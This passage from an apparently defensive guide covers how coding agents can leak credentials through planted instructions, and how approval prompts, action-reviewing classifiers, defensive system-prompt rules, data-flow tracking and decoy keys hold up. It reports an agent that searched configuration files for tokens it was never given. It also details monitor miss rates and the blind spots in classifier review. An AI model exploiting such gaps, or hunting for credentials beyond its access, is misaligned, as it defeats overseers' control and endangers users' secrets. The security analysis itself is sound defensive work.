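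For the second option, which looks easiest, Dana would have to do more than move the publishing token to another job, because the agent also needs a key for its model provider. Microsoft's researchers obtained such a key in their laboratory attack on the Claude Code GitHub Action. The agent still has sensitive access unless a broker outside its environment holds the key.

The third option requires Dana to block every channel through which the agent could leak credentials. Removing the tool that posts comments isn't enough if the agent can still fetch web pages or print to a public job log.

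She can restore automatic sorting by splitting the job. The agent reads the issue and chooses one label from a fixed list. An ordinary script then checks that the label is on the list and applies it. Only the script has access to the GitHub token, and it doesn't interpret the issue. A planted instruction could still produce the wrong label, but it couldn't control anything else. Replies and bug fixes still wait for a maintainer.

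### Approval prompts

When an agent needs all three abilities, the Rule of Two calls for supervision. The most common form of supervision is a prompt asking the user to approve each action. Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to a widely quoted figure from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

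A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Better evidence comes from a controlled study that Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

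Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The published figures imply the following breakdown.

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Adding a tired human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the detection rate from 89% to just under 90%.

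Developers may be more careful with real credentials than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the automated alternative. Still, Claude Code users seem to pay more attention when a question is rarer and more substantial. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Prompts are therefore probably most useful for a few important decisions, such as publishing a release.

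Many users also turn the prompts off. In June 2026, about 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had almost equally broad rules for programming-language interpreters. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions.

### Classifiers that review actions

The classifier in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results so that a planted instruction on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's explanations, because a hijacked agent could argue that a dangerous action was safe. The classifier then decides whether the user authorized the action. If a user asked for a bug fix and the agent tries to upload an environment file to an unknown site, the classifier can judge the upload unauthorized without knowing why the agent attempted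 it.

It decides in up to two stages. A fast filter that strongly favors blocking examines each action, and a slower check that writes out its reasoning reviews whatever the filter flags. The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic published results for an early version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test set | Actions | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
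|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The last row is closest to credential theft. If a hijacked agent made three attempts, each with an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 16% of the time. Auto mode limits repeated attempts by stopping after three blocks in a row and returning the decision to the user, but the user may be the same tired reviewer as before.

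The classifier mainly guards against the last stage of a theft. In the design Anthropic described, built-in file reads never reach it, so an agent can open a credential file and put the contents in its context without review. A read allowlist guards against that earlier stage.

Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, an outside AI safety organization, tested newer versions of the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic hadn't seen part of the test set, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples.

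In a second test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without the extra safeguards, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier's effect. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automated review. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when a second agent reviewed its requests, though other differences between the two modes may explain some of the reduction. The test used browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterward.

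Classifiers seem to do much worse when it is unclear what the user authorized. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous system-administration scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of the missed actions were file edits that never reached the classifier. This account is secondhand, and the test covered damaging changes rather than credential theft.

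### Defensive instructions

A developer can also add security rules to the agent's system prompt. For an agent on a build server, Microsoft advises rules that identify which text comes from strangers, forbid the agent from ever treating that text as instructions, and define its single job. Microsoft presents these rules as a way to block simple attacks, alongside stronger limits.

*SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a more detailed version. They used a language model to turn known attacks into a document of at most 10,000 characters, containing warning signs and instructions to refuse. The whole document goes into the system prompt before the session starts, so an attacker can't persuade the agent to skip loading it. They tested six models on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful coding requests.

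| Defense | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate model that filters requests | 42.7% |
| SkillShield document covering all types of attack | 43.6% |
| SkillShield document for the one type of attack being tested | 14.5% |

The result in the last row assumes that the defender knows in advance which type of attack is coming. A general-purpose coding agent would need the document that covers every type, and more than 40% of attacks still succeeded with that one. The broad document was weaker partly because the procedure for merging the rules dropped useful details. When the researchers joined the narrower documents directly, within the same length limit, the attack success rate for groups of related attacks fell from 36.2% to 26.5%.

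The defense seemed to cause few unnecessary refusals. With documents made from known attacks, the models refused an average of about 0.14% of 731 ordinary programming tasks on safety grounds. But the researchers didn't measure whether the agents could still complete those tasks, which matters because some attacks failed without a refusal. In one version of the test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of harmful requests, yet 92.5% of its attempts failed to complete the attack. If the long document made the model less competent, it could also make the model fail at legitimate work.

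RedCode also tests harmful requests without distinguishing those made by the user from those planted by a stranger, so the results are only indirect evidence about credential theft through a web page or tool description. Such a document may still be worthwhile as an extra layer, because it adds only about 2,400 tokens to the context and needs no second model.

### Tracking where data came from

Unlike a classifier, which judges each action separately, data-flow tracking labels each piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, and checks the label before a tool sends the data anywhere. For example, the label on the contents of Dana's credential file might permit sending them only to her company's database. A request to send them to another site would fail, however convincing the reason.

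In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a design of this kind called CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the necessary tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and enforces the rules. A planted instruction can change a value that the second model extracts, but it can't add a step to the program.

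On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantees cover only what the rules forbid, so someone has to write good rules for each tool.

Coding would probably be harder for such a system. An agent fixing a bug often can't plan its next step until it has read an error message, which may contain text from a stranger. Shell commands also cause difficulty because a single build can combine hundreds of files into one output. A cautious system would give that output the strictest label of any file involved, which could make ordinary results impossible to share.

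Auto mode includes a less strict version of the idea. Its classifier has rules about which kinds of data may go where, and it checks whether a repository is public or private before the agent pushes code to it. This causes less disruption, but a model applies the rules, so they don't offer the same guarantee.

### Detecting and containing a leak

A decoy credential can reveal a theft that the other protections missed. It looks like a real key but gives access to nothing, and its owner gets an alert when anyone tries to use it. Dana could put one in the credential file where a thief would expect to find a cloud key. The alert would come only after the thief had taken the secrets, and she would get no alert if the thief used only the real credentials.

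An alert doesn't always mean an attack. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. An agent like that could try the decoy without any planted instruction. Dana would still want to know, because the same behavior could lead the agent to use a real credential it was never meant to have.

To help show what happened, the harness can log tool calls and refused reads, the proxy can log the hosts contacted, and the service that issued a credential can log its use. The service's log is especially useful because it also covers use from the thief's own computer. Microsoft recommends alerts for new network addresses, sudden increases in traffic and calls to functions that the workflow has never used. These alerts are easier to interpret when each workflow has its own key.

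OpenAI advises revoking credentials immediately if a leak seems likely. The transcript may not show which credentials were sent out, so the affected company should first revoke every credential the agent could reach, then investigate. A masked credential is a partial exception because sandboxed commands never had its real value, but its log may still show misuse through the approved host.

The order of revocation matters when only one person is available. On Dana's laptop, the registry token, code-hosting token, model-provider key and SSH key take 25 minutes in total to revoke. The database password is more dangerous than any of them but takes two days. If she starts with the password, a thief could use the registry token during those two days to publish malicious versions of her library. Revoking the other four first leaves the password usable for only 25 minutes longer. With a colleague's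 help, she can start on the password and the other four at the same time.

Dana should create the replacement credentials on a different computer, or wait until someone has checked hers. If a malicious skill or a planted rule is still on her computer, the agent could leak the new credentials too.
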